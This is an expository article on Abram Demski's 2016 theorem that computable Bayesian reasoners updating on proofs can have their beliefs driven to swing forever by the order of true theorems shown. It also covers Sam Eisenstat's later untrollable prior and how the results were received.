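# "All Mathematicians are Trollable": Abram Demski's divergence theorem for Bayesian updating on proofs

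## Probabilities for mathematical statements, and why Demski wanted to update on proofs

"All mathematicians are trollable" is the informal name of a theorem that Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved in 2016. It concerns a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them by Bayes' rule when it sees a proof, where a computer program can calculate those probabilities. Someone can show this reasoner only true theorems and, by choosing which ones and in what order, push its probability for many unsettled statements as close to 0 or 1 as they like, and then push it back.

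The "mathematician" in the title is a state of belief, and the "troll" is an order of proofs. Nobody has to lie, and no second person is needed, since a reasoner could find its own proofs in a misleading order. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a research site, by 20 May 2016, the date of a follow-up called *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (2016) lists it as new. The theorem settled a question that Demski's earlier work had left open, and it is hard to understand without that work.

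### Uncertainty about what follows

Nobody knows the 10^100th digit of pi or has the computing power to find it. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people would still give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. The digit is not random, though, because the definition of pi fixes it. Similarly, before trying any divisors, number theorists guess that a large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

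This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. It differs from uncertainty about a coin or the weather, where the missing information is about the world. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that "a Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs," and someone who knew all the consequences of the definition of pi would know the digit. This limitation also matters in practice, for example when a reasoner wants to know which of two algorithms will run faster on some dataset without taking the time to run either (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016, *Inductive Coherence*).

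An exact treatment needs a fixed set of axioms, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA is assumed consistent throughout. A theorem is a sentence that PA proves. A refutable sentence is one whose negation PA proves (Demski's posts use "anti-theorem"). An undecidable sentence is one that PA neither proves nor refutes. The standard example is the sentence that expresses PA's own consistency. A claim about a specific digit of pi is never undecidable, because a long enough calculation amounts to a proof or a refutation.

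A probability assignment gives each sentence A a number P(A) between 0 and 1. It is computable if some program can calculate P(A) to any desired accuracy. It is coherent with PA if it meets these conditions:

- P(A) = 1 for every theorem A, and P(A) = 0 for every refutable A.
- P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever PA proves that A implies B.
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

A coherent assignment must give probability 1 to the true value of any digit of pi from the outset, and it can leave doubt only about undecidable sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such an assignment as the state of knowledge of a reasoner who has already thought forever.

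Propositional coherence is a much weaker requirement, applying the laws of probability only to the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A propositionally coherent assignment must give "A or not A" probability 1, and can never give "A and B" a higher probability than A. But it may treat "the digit is 3" and "the digit is 7" as unrelated, since nothing in their propositional form shows that they exclude each other. Truth tables can settle every question of this kind, so a program can meet this standard.

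### Why no program can be fully coherent

Suppose a computable assignment P were coherent with PA. Then one could write a program that takes any sentence, calculates its probability to within 1/4, and outputs "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This program would always halt. Since theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0, it would output "yes" on every theorem and "no" on every refutable sentence.

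No such program exists, a fact that logicians call the recursive inseparability of the theorems and the refutable sentences. Suppose there were such a program, and call it S. Since PA can express statements about programs and about its own sentences, there is a sentence D that amounts to "S answers 'no' on D". If S answers "no" on D, then PA can check the run step by step and so proves D, which means S should have answered "yes". If S answers "yes" on D, then PA can check that run as well and so refutes D, which means S should have answered "no".

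The argument uses only the first condition on the list. So every computable assignment gets some theorem or some refutable sentence wrong, as measured by the threshold of 1/2, however carefully we choose the starting probabilities.

### Random theories

One response is to define a coherent assignment anyway and settle for approximating it, as Demski did in 2012 in *Logical Prior Probability*. His method draws random sentences from a simple grammar that makes short sentences more likely than long ones. It adds each sentence to a list if it is consistent with those already there, discards it otherwise, and continues forever. The probability of a sentence A is the chance that A is eventually added to the list. To build the prior on top of PA, one starts the list with PA's axioms.

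This makes the probabilities coherent almost automatically. A theorem can never contradict the earlier sentences, so it stays eligible and is eventually drawn. A refutable sentence is never accepted. For an undecidable sentence A, the outcome depends on whether A, its negation, or other sentences that settle the question are drawn first. If no other sentences bore on A, and each draw had a 2% chance of producing A and a 1% chance of producing its negation, A would have probability 2/3.

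The difficult step is checking consistency. A program that searches for a contradiction will eventually find one if it exists, but no program can in general certify that none exists. Running the recipe exactly would take an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. Demski showed that a program can still approach the prior. It samples random theories one after another, searches longer for contradictions each time, backtracks when it finds one, and counts how often A and its negation turn up. The fraction of samples containing A converges to the true probability. The program cannot determine how close its estimate is, because that would make the prior computable, which the argument about S rules out.

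Even this kind of convergence has limits. MIRI's *New report* (2014) made public a result that Will Sawin and Demski had written up in July 2013. It concerns Π1 sentences, which have the form "every number n passes a certain mechanical test", and Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every n there is an m such that the pair passes". Sawin and Demski considered the requirement, which might seem reasonable, that confidence in a true Π1 sentence should rise towards 1 as confirmed cases accumulate. They proved that this requirement, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 sentences. The result leaves the 2012 prior's approximation intact, but it limits how much truth beyond what is provable any prior of this sort can capture.

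Another, more ordinary complaint is that convergence in the limit doesn't constrain the probabilities the program assigns today. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, an approximation could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof.

### Two ways of learning the same thing

Demski and Scott Garrabrant noticed that two ways of teaching a sentence X to a system with this kind of prior give different probabilities, as Demski's *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* explains. One can add X to the axioms before the random drawing starts, or leave the axioms alone and condition on X by Bayes' rule, replacing each P(A) with P(A and X)/P(X).

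A toy example shows the difference between conditioning on a sentence and adding it as an axiom. Suppose the language has only four sentences, S, not-S, X and not-X, where S implies X, and each draw picks one of the four with equal probability. If X is an axiom, S and not-S are equally likely to come first, so S gets probability 1/2. If X is not an axiom, S comes first a quarter of the time, and X then follows from it. X comes first another quarter of the time, and S follows in half of those cases, so S and X hold together with probability 3/8. X holds whenever S or X comes first, and in half the cases where not-S comes first, so P(X) is 5/8. Conditioning on X therefore gives S a probability of 3/5. This is higher than 1/2 because conditioning gives S credit for predicting X, which adding X as an axiom does not do.

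For finitely many axioms, one could define the first kind of learning to be the second. Demski thought this missed the point, because the mismatch returns as soon as a program approximates the prior. The program learns observed facts by Bayes' rule, but it learns proofs by throwing out samples found to be contradictory. That step did not resemble a Bayesian update in any of the proposals Demski and Garrabrant looked at.

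Paul Christiano's "paradox of ignorance" suggests that this is a fault. Two agents share a prior and a set of axioms, and both want to know whether every number x has some property that a machine can check. Suppose every number does have it, but PA cannot prove this. Both agents can use a checking machine, which gets slower as x gets larger. The agent with little computing power grows more confident as it watches the machine confirm small cases. The agent with a lot of computing power has already proved all the small cases and given them probability 1, so it learns nothing from seeing them confirmed and has to wait for the slow large ones. Its extra thinking seems to have put it at a disadvantage. Demski concedes that this is well short of a formal paradox, since proving a case internally might raise the probability of the general claim as much as observing it would, but getting a prior to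 behave that way is harder than it sounds.

The natural fix is to start with a prior that has no logic built in and update it on each proof by Bayes' rule. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* tries the simplest version, in which every sentence starts as an independent fair coin. Suppose we then prove that A implies B, where B appears in no earlier proof. This rules out "A true, B false" and leaves three equally likely combinations of truth values, only one of which makes A true, so the odds of A fall from 1:1 to 1:2. A second such proof lowers them to 1:4, and a tenth to 1:1024. Such proofs never run out, because A implies "A or B" for every B, and the prior treats "A or B" as another independent coin. Similarly, each proof that "A and B" implies A doubles the odds. The probability can settle only at 0 or 1, and for an undecidable sentence the order of the proof search determines which.

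Demski thought the prior was too crude, because each further proof of this sort should matter less than the last. Richer priors had other problems. The Solomonoff prior weights each sequence of truth values by the probability that a random program prints it, but it gives the logically consistent sequences a total probability of zero, and Bayes' rule cannot condition on an event of probability zero. Giving the programs a halting oracle fixes this, but no ordinary program can approximate the resulting prior, even in the limit.

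### Conditioning on provability

Demski's next proposal, in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, changes what the reasoner conditions on. When the reasoner finds a proof of x, it conditions on □x, the sentence "PA proves x". Proofs can be coded as numbers, so □x is itself a sentence of arithmetic and can have a probability like any other. Conditioning on □x must have the same effect as the old special adjustment, so P(x given □x) must equal 1 for any theorem x. Demski states the requirement more generally, for sets of sentences of which exactly one is true. Once the reasoner conditions on the provability of "exactly one of these ten claims about the digit holds", the ten probabilities must sum to 1.

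Demski calls the update naturalistic because it does not matter who found the proof. The reasoner gets the same kind of evidence from its own theorem-prover as from one in the next room, except that it knows its own perfectly. This resolves the paradox of ignorance, which arose only because proofs found inside the reasoner had different effects from proofs found outside it.

For the update to work, the reasoner must believe that what PA proves is true. PA can't supply this belief in general, because by Löb's theorem it proves "if □x, then x" only when it already proves x. The logic of what PA can prove about provability is called GL. In GL, □x is compatible with x being false, so the reasoner would learn little about x from □x. GL also has a rule for inferring □x from x. A reasoner that drew sentences at random and treated them as true would therefore have to count each one as provable, and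 would wrongly conclude that PA settles every question.

Demski therefore used GLS, the logic of the true statements about provability. GLS includes "if □x, then x" for every x and lacks the troublesome rule. It is also decidable, which means a program can always tell whether a finite list of sentences is consistent in GLS.

With GLS, the 2012 method works without an oracle. It draws sentences at random from a distribution that gives every sentence a positive probability, and keeps each one that is GLS-consistent with those already kept. P(x) is the probability that x is kept. To calculate it, a program follows the tree of possible draws, stops each branch when x or its negation is kept, and continues until the total probability of the unfinished branches is less than the permitted error. The naturalistic update follows automatically, because a list that contains □x can never admit the negation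 of x and so must eventually contain x.

The test is decidable because it analyses only "and", "or", "not", "if" and the box, and treats any other expression as an unanalysed unit. It therefore treats "for all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" as unrelated, though they are the same claim. All such knowledge has to come from proofs. The prior also cannot take account of a long proof search that fails, though such a failure ought to lower confidence somewhat. Demski sketched an extension to handle this, using sentences about proofs up to a given length, but did not construct it.

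### What the earlier self would endorse

A commenter on the post asked why a reasoner should not just condition on x, since that is what the proof establishes. Demski answered by appealing to reflective consistency, which requires a reasoner to take in new mathematics in a way its past self would have approved. The past self does not assume that whatever its later self proves is true. It would endorse updating on "a proof of x has turned up", and if someone had built it to update on x instead, it would want to remove that rule.

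The motivation comes from a puzzle by Vladimir Slepnev, a version of the decision theory problem called counterfactual mugging. Before learning the millionth binary digit of pi, a near-omniscient and trustworthy being named Omega committed to a rule. If the digit is 0, Omega asks you for $100. If it is 1, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been 0. Omega has now computed the digit, tells you that it is 0, and asks for the money.

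Someone who has not worked out the digit and gives each value probability 1/2 would value a policy of paying at half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Someone who already knew that the digit was 0, and considered only the possibilities consistent with that, would refuse to pay. So the first reasoner has a reason to avoid becoming like the second, and a system that improves its beliefs by proving theorems comes into conflict with its earlier plans.

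Demski was inclined to accept the verdict of a fixed prior that does not know the digit, and to judge every policy from that prior. But most mathematical questions involve no Omega, and in those cases such a reasoner should behave just like one that updates as it learns. Conditioning on □x, the statement that x is provable, achieves this at least roughly. The part of a policy's expected value that comes from worlds where x is provable ranks policies just as the updated beliefs would, so the reasoner's earlier and later selves agree on which policy to follow.

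*All Mathematicians are Trollable* points out a weakness in the argument. A reasoner observes a particular proof, and reducing that observation to the bare statement that a proof exists may not be justified. By 18 June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski was calling the choice of GLS-coherence as a model of bounded rationality "highly questionable".

Before the theorem, when Demski first proposed the update, the worry was more specifically about convergence. The fair-coin prior had failed because its probabilities never settled on sensible values as proofs came in. The GLS prior was supposed to be better, but Demski had not shown that its probabilities converge to anything coherent as it conditions on one theorem after another.

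## How true theorems can drive a belief up and down without end

For any computable prior with naturalistic updates, *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how to order theorems so that some probabilities swing forever instead of converging. The same is true for a reasoner that conditions on the theorems themselves rather than on their provability. That case is easier to follow, and its proof, which is mainly Garrabrant's, gave Demski the idea for the other one.

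### Halving the odds

The proof starts with a reasoner whose probabilities are computable and propositionally coherent, and an unsettled sentence x whose probability is neither 0 nor 1. The proof also assumes that no theorem of PA has probability zero, which Demski calls weak non-dogmatism. This assumption is mild, since a reasoner that violated it could not update on some of the theorems it might see.

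The troll first looks for a theorem t that the reasoner would doubt if x were true, meaning that P(t given x) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, then every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given x, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by comparing this probability with 1/2, but recursive inseparability rules out any such program.

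The troll then shows the reasoner a proof of "x implies t". PA proves this because it proves t, whether or not t has anything to do with x. As with the fair-coin prior, the proof eliminates the case where x is true and t is false. If P(x) and P(t given x) are both 1/2, the probabilities change like this:

| Case | Before | After seeing "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x true, t false | 1/4 | 0 |
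| x false | 1/2 | 2/3 |

So x falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In general, the update multiplies the odds of x by P(t given x), because it removes the part of x's probability where t fails and none of the probability of not-x.

The troll can now repeat this step. Two theorems joined by "and" make another theorem, so every theorem still has a nonzero probability after the update, and the troll can use the same argument to find a new theorem that the reasoner doubts given x. Halving the odds of x ten times lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/1025.

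A program that only approximates probabilities may never determine whether a number is exactly 1/2, so the argument needs a margin. If every theorem had probability above 0.51 given x, every refutable sentence would be below 0.49, and calculating to within 0.01 would separate the two, which no program can do. So there is always a theorem at 0.51 or less, and the same holds for any other number above 1/2. Ten steps at 0.51 take x to about 1/840, which works just as well for the troll.

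To raise the probability of x, the troll lowers the probability of not-x in the same way. It finds a theorem t with P(t given not-x) at most 1/2 and shows a proof of "not-x implies t", which at least doubles the odds of x. Twenty doublings raise the probability of x from 1/1025 to 1024/1025.

Demski compares the downward move to learning about the Banach-Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this conclusion hard to believe may doubt the axiom. The troll's implications make the reasoner doubt t in the same way, but this doubt is misplaced because t is true regardless of x.

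The troll shows "x implies t" but not t itself. This matters because learning t would multiply the odds of x by P(t given x)/P(t given not-x), which would leave the probability of x unchanged if t were equally likely either way. As a remedy, a commenter on the post suggested a theorem-prover that always follows "x implies t" with "not-x implies t". Together these are equivalent to t, and the commenter expected the probability of x to stay within some range. But a troll can get around this by using "x implies t" as its theorem in place of t. The first proof then has the same content as before, while the second, "not-x implies that x implies t", is true by propositional logic alone and has no effect.

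Moving the probability of x up and down forever requires a further assumption. Weak non-dogmatism guarantees positive probability only to theorems, and an undecidable x is not a theorem. If the reasoner gave "x and t" probability zero for some theorem t, a proof of "x implies t" would reduce the probability of x to zero, and Bayes' rule could never raise it again. So x and not-x must each have positive probability in conjunction with every theorem the troll shows.

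### Conditioning on provability does not help

Garrabrant's version shows that the divergence doesn't depend on conditioning on □x ("PA proves x"), the unusual choice that Demski expected some readers to blame. The naturalistic reasoner still needs a separate proof, because the troll has to act on a different sentence, ◊x, which means "PA does not refute x". A GLS reasoner accepts that whatever PA proves is true, so x can hold only if ◊x does. P(x) is therefore never higher than P(◊x), and the troll can force P(x) down by lowering P(◊x).

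The proof in the post contains a mistake. Its lemma states that P(◊y given ◊x) is at most 1/2 for some theorem y. In one of the two cases, Demski has a refutable sentence c for which "PA proves not-c" has a probability of at most 1/2, and he needs the same bound for "PA does not prove c". But the first statement implies the second, so the second is at least as probable and may exceed 1/2. The post reverses this inequality. The lemma itself can be false. A reasoner who suspects that PA proves hardly anything will think it likely, for every theorem y, that PA does not refute y.

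The theorem still holds, because its proof can use a different separator. If PA does not refute x, it cannot prove both "x implies y" and "x implies not-y", since together they would refute x. So, given ◊x, the probability that PA proves the first plus the probability that it proves the second is at most 1. Now suppose that for every theorem y, "PA proves that x implies y" had a probability above 1/2 given ◊x. For every refutable y, that probability would then be below 1/2, because not-y is a theorem. Comparing it with 1/2 would again separate theorems from refutable sentences. So for some theorem y, this probability is at most 1/2, with the same small margin for approximation.

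The troll shows the reasoner a proof of "x implies y" for this y. If PA refutes x, it proves that x implies anything, so the proof was bound to exist. The reasoner gave the proof a probability of at most 1/2 of existing if PA does not refute x. Bayes' rule therefore cuts the odds of ◊x at least in half, which is the post's Theorem 1.

Suppose the reasoner starts 80% confident that PA does not refute x, which is odds of 4:1. Twelve halvings bring this to 1:1024. By then the reasoner is almost certain that PA refutes x, and x has a probability of at most 1/1025. If x is undecidable, PA does not refute it, so the reasoner has become almost certain of something false after seeing only true theorems. The same procedure applied to not-x makes the reasoner almost certain that PA proves x, and so drives the probability of x towards 1.

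The two corollaries show that the troll can push the reasoner's belief in x as low as it likes if the reasoner assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to x being refutable, and as high as it likes if the same holds for x being provable. Some sentences are therefore safe from the troll. For example, a GLS reasoner is certain from the start that PA proves no contradiction, so no troll can move its belief in PA's consistency, even though that sentence is undecidable. In Garrabrant's version, the troll can target any x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which is why Demski calls direct conditioning "a little worse".

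To make a belief swing endlessly (Theorem 2), the troll needs sentences for which both a proof and a refutation keep positive probability, however many theorems the reasoner has seen. If there were none, one of the two probabilities would eventually reach zero for every sentence, and a program could wait to see which. The probability of a proof never reaches zero for a theorem, and the probability of a refutation never reaches zero for a refutable sentence, so the program would always halt and correctly separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. This argument assumes that the program can recognise when a probability has reached zero. With the GLS prior it can, because only a contradiction in GLS produces a zero and GLS is decidable.

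The troll can then insert other theorems into any sequence of theorems the reasoner was going to learn. In round n, it takes the first n sentences that are still open in both directions and pushes the reasoner's probability for each below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. (Demski's version uses n halvings followed by n doublings, but the corollaries let the troll continue until it reaches these levels.) The reasoner still learns every theorem in the original sequence, so its beliefs can swing forever even if it eventually sees everything PA proves.

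The troll can manipulate a reasoner's beliefs about decidable sentences too, as long as they haven't yet been proved or refuted. The reasoner could be 99.9% sure that a conjecture is false on the day before someone proves it. This matters for an objection Demski considers, that beliefs about undecidable sentences don't matter much because a proof or refutation will eventually settle all the others.

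### Predicting the troll

An obvious objection is that the reasoner ignores how its source selects evidence. Suppose someone shows you balls from a ball pit, and every one is red. You should conclude that most of the balls are red if the person is picking at random, but much less if they are choosing which balls to show you. Someone at MIRI argued in a discussion of the theorem that a reasoner that expected the troll to bring evidence against x would not need to change its mind when the evidence came. Demski found the idea reasonable but had not worked out how to model it.

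Demski's follow-up post blocks one way of doing so. It considers a prior that is very good at predicting which implications will turn out to be provable. If the reasoner was already nearly sure that PA proves "x implies y", seeing the proof hardly changes their beliefs. The troll's theorems would then multiply the odds of ◊x by factors that approach 1. This saves the reasoner only if the factors approach 1 quickly enough. For example, the product of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on never falls below 0.28, so a reasoner with these factors would be safe, but the product of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on falls to zero.

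Demski proved that the product always falls to zero against a simple troll that goes through all the theorems y of PA in a fixed order and shows "x implies y" for each. The product is the probability, given ◊x, that all the implications so far are provable. If it levelled off at 0.1, it would at some point be below 0.11. From then on, given ◊x and the implications already shown, the probability that all the remaining ones are provable would be above 0.1/0.11, and so above 0.9. The probability that "x implies y" is provable would then be above 0.9 for each theorem y and below 0.1 for each refutable y. This would again give a separator, and the same argument works for any positive limit.

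This troll does not need to calculate the reasoner's probabilities or search for surprising theorems. It succeeds even if the reasoner has far more computing power and knows the troll's program, because the hypothesis that PA refutes x predicts all the troll's theorems with certainty, while no computable reasoner can predict them nearly as well on the hypothesis that PA does not refute x. Demski had heard of a related result, called "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell", which says that any computable distribution used to model mathematics must accumulate unlimited log-loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the truth shrinks.

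A reasoner can defeat the troll by proving each theorem before the troll does, in an order of its own, so that the troll's proofs give it nothing new to update on. But if it chooses what to prove by guessing what the troll will show next, the troll still controls the order of its updates. A reasoner that finds all its own proofs must instead worry that its own order could drive its beliefs up and down.

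The reasoner doesn't notice that something is wrong because it considers each swing a fluke. A Bayesian's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, so a reasoner at 1/1025 can give at most a 1 in 1024 chance to ever reaching 1024/1025. Yet it reaches 1024/1025, falls back, and then does the same again. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, dated 25 May 2016, Demski traces this to the fact that any computable distribution gives the logically consistent outcomes a total probability of zero. The reasoner has ruled out the truth in advance, so it keeps attributing the troll's success to extraordinary luck.

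Bayesian beliefs can also swing forever outside logic. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) describes someone who considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it is biased towards heads and that it is biased towards tails. The evidence shifts back and forth between them and returns to a tie infinitely often, so the two probabilities never settle. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair solves the problem. A computable prior could not add a comparable hypothesis in logic, because the missing hypothesis is a complete and consistent theory that extends PA.

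This also calls into question the argument for conditioning on proofs at all. The reasoner's earlier self was supposed to endorse the Bayesian update, and it still does, because it gives the troll's success no weight. Demski's first reaction was that the theorem was "concerning but not yet totally damning". By June, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski had decided that the original argument conflated two kinds of endorsement. One is that the later self's beliefs should match the earlier self's conditional probabilities. The other is that the earlier self should trust the later self's judgement, so if it learns that the later self will give a claim a probability of 70%, it should give the claim 70% too. The second implies the first only if the earlier self can predict exactly how its later self will respond to a proof. A reasoner that has not yet done the later calculations usually can't,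 so it could approve of its later beliefs without requiring them to come from Bayes' rule.

### Misleading oneself

Demski mainly worried that such mathematicians might be "trolling themselves". A reasoner's own theorem-prover has the same effect as a troll if it happens to produce many consequences of x before consequences of not-x.

In the comments on *Bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* (2017), its author, who writes as nostalgebraist, gives calculations that show how easily this could happen. They start with several independent statements, each with a probability of 0.7, and then update on a chain of implications in which each statement implies the next. The probability of the last statement rises to 0.95 with three statements, 0.99 with five, and 0.99988 with ten. Starting from 0.5 also works, though more slowly, with the last of ten statements reaching 10/11. Such chains are easy to come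 up with. For example, "California is a US state in 2100" implies "the US exists in 2100", and one could add many steps before, after and between.

Another commenter gave the usual Bayesian answer, which is to assign some probability to the evidence coming from an adversary and raise it as the evidence becomes more lopsided. nostalgebraist replied that the problem does not require an adversary, because logical facts could arrive in a fair order and still come in clumps that push a belief a long way up or down. An independent prior is crude, and a better one would change less with each implication. But Demski's follow-up shows that even a very good computable prior, if it conditions on provability, still shifts a long way when the implications all point in one direction for long enough.

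These results apply when a troll chooses the order in which a reasoner with computable beliefs conditions on theorems, or on their provability. They don't show that beliefs diverge under every order. Demski hoped that a prior might converge under every order that took no more computing power to produce than the prior used, but the troll in the follow-up is simple enough to rule this out. It remained possible that beliefs would converge under some large class of well-behaved orders, such as ones that balance the consequences of x against those of not-x, and Demski asked what principles a reasoner should follow in deciding which proofs to look at next. According to Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician*, it also remained open until 2018 whether a Bayesian reasoner could avoid divergence by conditioning on additional information beyond the theorem or its provability.

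## Eisenstat's prior: a Bayesian reasoner that cannot be trolled

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, settled this question in 2017, and Demski published the answer in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's reasoner has computable probabilities and learns only by Bayes' rule, yet no sequence of theorems can push its belief in an open sentence past limits fixed from the start. It uses each theorem's position in the sequence of announcements as well as the theorem itself.

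### Announcements as random draws

The construction starts with a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. A random process draws sentences from μ forever, discarding any sentence that contradicts those already kept by propositional logic alone. P(x) is the probability that x appears in the resulting sequence.

Up to this point, the construction is Demski's 2012 prior with an easier consistency test. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the sequence of drawn sentences as the list of things the reasoner will be told, in order. When the first proof arrives, the reasoner conditions on "this was the first sentence drawn", then on "this was the second" when the second arrives, and so on.

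Conditioning on the first n draws has the same effect as putting those n sentences on the list before the drawing starts. So learning a sentence by Bayes' rule now gives the same result as adding it as an axiom, whereas Demski and Garrabrant had found that the two gave different answers. In the earlier toy example, where S implies X, conditioning on the truth of X gave S a probability of 3/5, while making X an axiom gave 1/2. Conditioning on "X was drawn first" also gives 1/2. The drawback is that S now gains less probability from having correctly predicted X.

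The halving argument depended on "x implies t" being automatically true if x is false. The troll's evidence therefore had probability 1 given not-x, and at most 1/2 given x. Eisenstat's reasoner instead conditions on "x implies t" having come up at step n. Even if x is false, this is only one of infinitely many sentences that could have come up at that step, so the probability that it comes up is less than 1 given not-x. The troll can no longer count on halving the odds each time.

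The 2016 theorem still holds for this prior if the reasoner ignores the order of the sequence. If it conditioned only on the fact that "x implies t" appears somewhere in the sequence, which amounts to conditioning on the implication being true, a troll could push the probability of an undecidable x as low or as high as it liked.

### The bound

Call x open if the sentences announced so far neither prove nor refute it by propositional logic. The probability that the next draw is x equals μ(x) divided by the total weight of the sentences that are still consistent with the list. That total is at most 1, so the probability is at least μ(x). Similarly, the next draw is not-x with probability at least μ(not-x), and after that x can never appear. So for any open x,

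μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not-x).

The argument makes no assumption about which sentences the reasoner has seen or who chose them, so it covers every possible troll.

For example, suppose x and not-x each have weight 0.05, and the troll announces "x implies y₁", "x implies y₂" and so on, where each yᵢ is a theorem. Drawing not-y₁ would now rule out x, so not-y₁ joins not-x as a rival that x has to beat. If the negations have weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, each half the one before, their total weight is 0.4. Ignoring compound sentences, the lowest that P(x) can go is as follows:

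| Implications announced | Total weight of the negations | P(x) is at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.05/0.30 ≈ 0.167 |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 |
| Three | 0.35 | 0.05/0.45 ≈ 0.111 |
| All of them | 0.4 | 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 |

The troll can announce infinitely many implications, but their combined effect is limited because the weights have a finite sum. The true values are somewhat higher than these, since the process might draw y₁ first, which excludes not-y₁. Compound sentences such as "not-y₁ or not-y₂" also rule out x, and they could lower P(x) below 0.1, but never below 0.05.

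### Why a program can calculate it

To find the probability of a particular draw, a program has to compute the total weight of the sentences that are still consistent. It lists sentences one by one, checks each with a truth table, and stops when the sentences it hasn't reached have less total weight than the permitted error.

To find P(x), the algorithm follows the possible sequences of draws until nearly all of them have settled x. It can calculate in advance how many draws this will take. In the example, each draw has at least a 10% chance of being x or not-x, so the probability that x is still open after 44 draws is below 1%. The 2012 prior has no such guarantee because its consistency test needs an oracle.

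### Convergence, whatever the order

The bound alone would allow P(x) to swing between 0.05 and 0.95 forever. The reasoner doesn't expect this, because it is certain that every sentence or its negation will eventually be announced, which would settle every probability at 0 or 1. But someone who announces only theorems of PA will never announce an undecidable sentence or its negation, so convergence still needs a proof.

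Demski gave a proof in the post, and a commenter gave a simpler version of its main step. For any sentence x and tolerance ε, some finite set Φ of sentences has a total weight above 1 − μ(x)ε/2, since the weights sum to 1. The sentences outside Φ then have a total weight below μ(x)ε/2, so repeated draws from μ will produce x before any sentence outside Φ with probability greater than 1/(1 + ε/2), which is more than 1 − ε/2. If x has weight 0.05 and ε is 0.02, Φ needs a weight above 0.9995, and x comes before any sentence outside Φ with a probability of more than 99%.

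When the draw reaches x, either the process accepts it or the list already contradicts it. Either way, the outcome depends only on the announcements so far and on draws from Φ. The announcements affect the outcome only by ruling out combinations of truth values for the sentences in Φ. There are finitely many combinations, and one that is ruled out stays ruled out, so eventually the announcements stop ruling out new ones. After that, P(x) stays within ε/2 of a fixed number, so any two later values differ by at most ε. This holds for every ε, so P(x) converges.

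The same argument shows that the limit does not depend on the order in which theorems are announced. If some finite group of announced sentences rules out a combination, the whole group will eventually be announced in any ordering. Two reasoners who start with the same μ and eventually see the same theorems therefore end up with the same beliefs, even if a troll chose the order for one of them. A troll can still affect the limit by never announcing some theorems.

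If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit of its beliefs is fully coherent with PA, even though the prior started with only propositional logic. The limit is Demski's 2012 prior built on PA, with μ as the distribution for the draws. Whenever a finite group of sentences contradicts PA, PA proves that they are not all true. Once the reasoner has seen that theorem, propositional logic is enough to exclude the group. No program can calculate the limit, since it is coherent with PA, but a program can calculate the reasoner's beliefs at every stage. It cannot, in general, determine how close those beliefs are to the limit.

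### The illustrated version and its reception

In March 2018, Demski published *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* on the discussion site LessWrong. The hand-drawn post began as a talk for an AI safety reading group run by Sören Elverlin. It covers both the 2016 theorem and Eisenstat's prior, and spells out steps that the January post had left to the reader.

LessWrong later held a vote on the best posts of 2018, in which 59 people rated 75 posts. According to *2018 Review* (2020), the illustrated version came eighth among the posts about AI and was the only post to receive no negative votes. The book of essays that followed includes a piece by Demski called "Is There an Untrollable Mathematician?", as the table of contents in Ben Pace's *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* shows.

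Professional opinion of the result was more reserved. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes it as a Bayesian solution to one of the basic problems that led researchers to develop non-Bayesian methods. Garrabrant, who led that part of MIRI's research, rated it 2, for "weak-to-modest" progress, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 modest. One reader of the illustrated version said it had helped convince them that Bayesian epistemology cannot work for a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. This is an odd conclusion to draw from a Bayesian success, but other readers' objections make it easier to understand.

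### What the bound does not protect

One commenter pointed out that the prior is still trollable in a weaker sense. Since the weights sum to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and the probabilities of all the others can still swing between 0.01 and 0.99. Similarly, for any ε > 0, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can swing between ε and 1 − ε. The commenter found it unnatural to protect some sentences and not others, because PA has infinite families of sentences that seem essentially the same, such as the successive cases of a proof by induction.

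To manipulate P(x), the troll would choose a theorem y such that y and not-y have equal weights, far greater than the weights of x and not-x. The process will then almost certainly draw y or not-y before it gets to x. If the troll has announced "x implies y", drawing not-y first rules out x. This happens about half the time, so P(x) falls by about half. Announcing that x implies each of seven such theorems, if they are unrelated to each other, lowers P(x) from 1/2 to about 1/256. Announcing the seven theorems themselves then makes the implications irrelevant and returns P(x) to about 1/2. Seven more implications, this time from not-x, raise it to about 255/256.

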